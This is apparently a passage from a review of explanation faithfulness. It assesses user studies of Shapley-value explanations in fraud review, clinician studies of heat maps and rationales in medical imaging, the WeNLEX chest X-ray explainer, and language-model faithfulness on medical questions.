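It is still unclear whether faithfulness measured on one task holds on another, and the available evidence is discouraging. The fluency of an explanation does not help settle the question, because fluent text looks much the same across tasks. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped observers far more on questions about diabetes than on moral dilemmas. Doi and colleagues found that training for faithfulness also carries over unevenly.

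A change of language may have a similar effect. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) examines models that classify text in another language and explain their predictions in English. The evidence the models cite can become more sufficient on its own for the prediction, while the prediction depends on it less. The explanation would look tidier to a reader, although the model could have reached the same label from other parts of the text.

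Relying on self-explanations in a new domain therefore requires repeating the faithfulness tests there, with a control suited to that domain. For rationales, the equivalent of the random ranking is how often they mention words that had no effect, or how well an observer predicts the model without seeing the rationales. Both can change with the domain, as the random scores did between Yelp and IMDB.

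## Use in medicine and fraud detection

Doctors and fraud analysts use explanations to decide what to do about a patient or a payment. Researchers can ask whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it increases the professional's trust, and whether it leads to better decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a faithful explanation can lead to a worse decision if it increases trust in a wrong prediction.

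### Eight kinds of Shapley value in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of baseline matters to people who review risky cases. They used four public datasets on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit, plus card payments from a real fraud-detection system. Thirty-seven people, only five of them professional fraud analysts, did 3,735 case reviews. Nearly half the group rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The models were logistic regressions and ensembles of decision trees, so the results may not carry over to deep networks.

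Reviewers saw the model's risk score and the details of the case. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short, automatically generated reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The layout was always the same, and reviewers did not know which of eight versions of Shapley values they were seeing. The versions differed in what replaced the absent features. Trained networks estimated the values, as in FastSHAP.

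The table gives odds ratios for accuracy, confidence and clarity. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the odds were the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average for all the explanations. The last column shows how often the estimate gave the same top feature as a much longer KernelSHAP calculation.

| Replacement for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature correct |
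|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Counterfactual inputs | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Data with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

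No version reliably changed accuracy, which depended much more on how wrong the model's score was. However, the accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. For the version with the highest accuracy, the standard error is compatible with an odds ratio from about 0.8 to 1.7. No version reliably sped up decisions either, and a typical decision took about 16% longer with the zero baseline.

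Confidence rose most with conditional values, counterfactual inputs and average values. If half the reviewers would report strong confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 corresponds to 61% reporting it with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Their results support the narrower claim that some explanations made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Demonstrating automation bias would require evidence that explanations made reviewers more likely to follow wrong scores.

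The two versions that raised confidence most also estimated their Shapley values least accurately. With counterfactual inputs, the network's estimates ranked the wrong feature first almost half the time. The comparison therefore only partly separates the effect of each definition from that of estimation error. It still shows that people can gain confidence from attributions that are wrong even by their own definition.

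Standard metrics did not predict which explanations reviewers found clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the version that used data with chosen outputs had the best insertion score, but reviewers rated these two the least clear. Across individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Reviewers were less confident when a few features held most of the attribution, although designers often assume such explanations are easier to use. A good deletion score therefore cannot replace a test with users, though these results do not discredit the metrics as tests of faithfulness.

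### Trust and diagnosis in medical imaging

The medical evidence looks more favourable at first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps were the most common type of explanation. Twenty studies used Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, and nine used SHAP. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 that measured it.

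Many of these studies are weak. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias, and 33 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers assessed understanding, trust, decisions, usefulness, preference and safety, but not faithfulness, so a study could count as a success even if its heat maps misrepresented the network.

Another problem is that some studies compared an AI prediction plus an explanation with no AI at all. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The rise from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues count the overall rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among their 23 positive results, so that total does not measure how often the explanation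 itself helped.

Other low-risk studies were also discouraging. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more detailed explanations lowered accuracy and did not affect trust.

Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians preferred SHAP to other explanations 58% of the time, but they followed the AI 86% of the time in a test that included deliberate errors.

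Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use examples or clinical concepts. The 118 participants in the largest study they cite for this preferred altered images, which showed what would change the prediction, over heat maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. However, the participants were not experts, and the study reported advantages in understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than diagnosis.

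An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found less agreement about trust. Of the ten studies it examined, five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the result depended on the explanation. In one of the ten, marks on X-rays helped internal and emergency physicians make more accurate diagnoses but did not make them more confident. Radiologists, who already had the relevant training, did not benefit. In another study, on chemotherapy prescriptions, explanations made 41 practitioners more willing to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them spot the wrong ones.

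### Rationales and heat maps compared

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, separated the effects of right and wrong advice in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students. Each participant judged 80 chest X-rays, and an AI suggested one finding for each. They saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a rationale and 20 with both. The participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of its suggestions were right.

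Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy with rationales alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave only a rationale, and 63.8% on average with the other kinds of explanation.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, so the ratings measure correctness about the X-ray, not faithfulness. Correct information could make wrong advice more harmful. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was in the more correct half, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it than without an explanation. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation.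 In another case, errors in the explanation helped participants see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Combining rationales with heat maps worked best when the explanations were good for correct advice and poor for wrong advice. Accuracy in these cases was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a doctor cannot tell in advance which cases these are, and the combination had no significant benefit overall.

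The participants' preferences did not match these results. On average, they ranked rationales first and heat maps last, just below no explanation. They also judged the heat-map model to be 17% less accurate than the rationale model, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose explanations by asking its doctors might therefore pick the kind that protects them least from the AI's errors.

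### How chest X-ray rationales are made and scored

The rationales in that experiment came from a network trained on MIMIC-NLE, a dataset released in 2022. It contains about 38,000 explanations extracted from radiologists' reports using clinically validated rules and an automatic labelling program. A typical explanation links a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, to visible evidence, such as a cloudy area at the base of a lung. Networks trained on these data follow the predict-then-explain order. The text generator receives the image features, the predictions and the name of one diagnosis, and learns to reproduce the radiologist's sentence. As with e-SNLI, this training does not measure what the classifier used to make its predictions.

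Rio-Torto and colleagues designed WeNLEX to tie the text more closely to the classifier. It needs only five clinician-written explanations for each diagnosis. Training works as follows:

1. The explainer receives the classifier's features and predictions, and produces a vector that represents a sentence.
2. One part of the loss makes these vectors resemble, as a group, the vectors of the clinicians' sentences.
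3. Another network turns each vector into a synthetic X-ray, which the classifier then processes.
4. The rest of the loss is low if the synthetic X-rays give the classifier similar features to the original and lead it to the same diagnoses.

The sentence is meant to contain enough of what the classifier detected to reconstruct its response. But the synthetic X-ray comes from the vector, and a decoder turns the vector into words only after training. The vector may therefore carry information that the sentence omits, and CAuSE has the same problem. The matching features may also have had no effect on the diagnosis, like the seeds in the brambling photograph.

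The table compares two versions of WeNLEX with a fully supervised model. The post-hoc version explains a frozen classifier, and the other two systems train the classifier together with the explainer. Rio-Torto and colleagues count the first three rows as measures of faithfulness.

| Score | Fully supervised | WeNLEX, post-hoc | WeNLEX, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with predicted evidence (out of 100) | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
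| Diagnoses changed by masking | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Size of the change in output | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Observer's accuracy from the text alone | 90.0% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Observer's accuracy from image and text | 88.3% | 88.8% | 86.9% |

The supervised model beats post-hoc WeNLEX on all three measures. The two models explain different classifiers, so this does not prove that the supervised text is more faithful. But it does not support the claim that WeNLEX's training makes explanations more faithful than full supervision does.

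The measures are also doubtful. The first checks whether the text mentions the same evidence, such as an opacity in the lung, as the classifier predicted alongside the diagnosis. The original MIMIC-NLE test compared the text with the evidence in the radiologist's explanation, which measures plausibility. The new version is closer to the classifier, but the explainer receives the predicted evidence as input and could simply repeat it. The classifier may also predict both an opacity and pneumonia without using one to reach the other. The differences in this row are also small. Across three training runs, the post-hoc version's score had a standard deviation of 1.2.

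For the masking test, a separate chest X-ray model called CheXagent finds the region that the text describes. The researchers cover that region and check whether the classifier changes its diagnosis. This comes closest to a test of faithfulness, but the published results include no control that covers a random region of the same size. Such a control is needed because the covered patch itself may cause many of the changes. An early version of WeNLEX produced very similar explanations for all images with the same diagnosis, yet masking changed 94.7% of diagnoses, more than for the final post-hoc version.

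CheXagent also serves as the observer in the last two rows. It predicts the classifier's label more accurately from post-hoc WeNLEX's text alone than from the text and image together. The text probably leaks the label through phrases such as "consistent with pneumonia".

### Language models on medical questions

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used Matton and colleagues' changed-concept test on medical exam questions to see which choices by developers and users affect faithfulness. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models, varying the worked examples in the prompt, how they asked for the explanation, and whether the Llama models were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests).

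Without worked examples, the most accurate model had the lowest faithfulness score.

| Model | Correct answers | Faithfulness (90% interval) | Faithfulness when answering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 0.17 (−0.11 to 0.47) | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B | 78% | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.51) | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B | 44% | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.59) | 0.42 |

McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly affects faithfulness and that instruction tuning improves it. They base the second conclusion on faithfulness rising from 0.08 to 0.22 in the larger Llama model and from 0.02 to 0.29 in the smaller one. But the medical test had only 20 questions, the intervals include zero for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and the intervals for tuned and untuned models overlap heavily. The researchers also suggest that tuned models may score better because they follow instructions more consistently,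 which makes their answers and explanations easier to score.

The study does support the more modest claim that a high exam score is weak evidence of faithful explanations. A hospital would have to test exam performance and faithfulness separately, with far more than 20 questions. It also could not rely on simulatability alone, despite the gains that Mayne and colleagues found on patient records.

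### SHAP values rewritten as text

Some developers combine the two kinds of explanation by calculating Shapley values and asking a language model to put them into words. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to heart-rhythm readings from wearable sensors. The classifier is an ensemble of decision trees that uses 40 measurements of each heartbeat. The system selects the three to five measurements with the largest SHAP values and puts them into a prompt, along with the prediction and the model's confidence. A language model writes a short report from the prompt, under instructions to use only this evidence.

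Twelve cardiologists looked at sample explanations for normal and abnormal beats and rated their agreement with five statements. Eleven of them reported greater trust in the system. This shows that the cardiologists liked the explanations, but they had no way to check whether the explanations were faithful.

Suppose the classifier flags a premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. Such a beat usually arrives early and has a wide QRS complex, the spike that marks the contraction of those chambers. The report attributes the classification to the wide QRS complex, but the classifier actually relied on the timing. A cardiologist could confirm from the trace that the complex is wide and agree that this is a sign of the condition. The report would be convincing and correct about the heartbeat, but unfaithful to the classifier.

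Khalid and colleagues similarly conclude that the classifier as a whole has not learned spurious correlations, because the measurements with the largest average SHAP values include some that cardiologists also consider important, such as QRS duration and the interval to the next beat. But this overlap cannot rule out a shortcut that affects only some patients, or one that works through a measurement cardiologists consider important.

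The Shapley values may well be accurate here, since the classifier consists of decision trees, but having a language model rewrite them adds other risks. The report leaves out at least 35 of the 40 measurements, and the model adds a clinical interpretation that is not in the numbers. In Hong and Roth's comparison, rewording also made attributions less useful to the observer.

A better survey would include some reports based on the SHAP values of a different heartbeat, and some that explain wrong predictions. If the cardiologists approved of these as often as they approved of the genuine reports, their approval would reflect how well the text reads rather than how well it describes the classifier.
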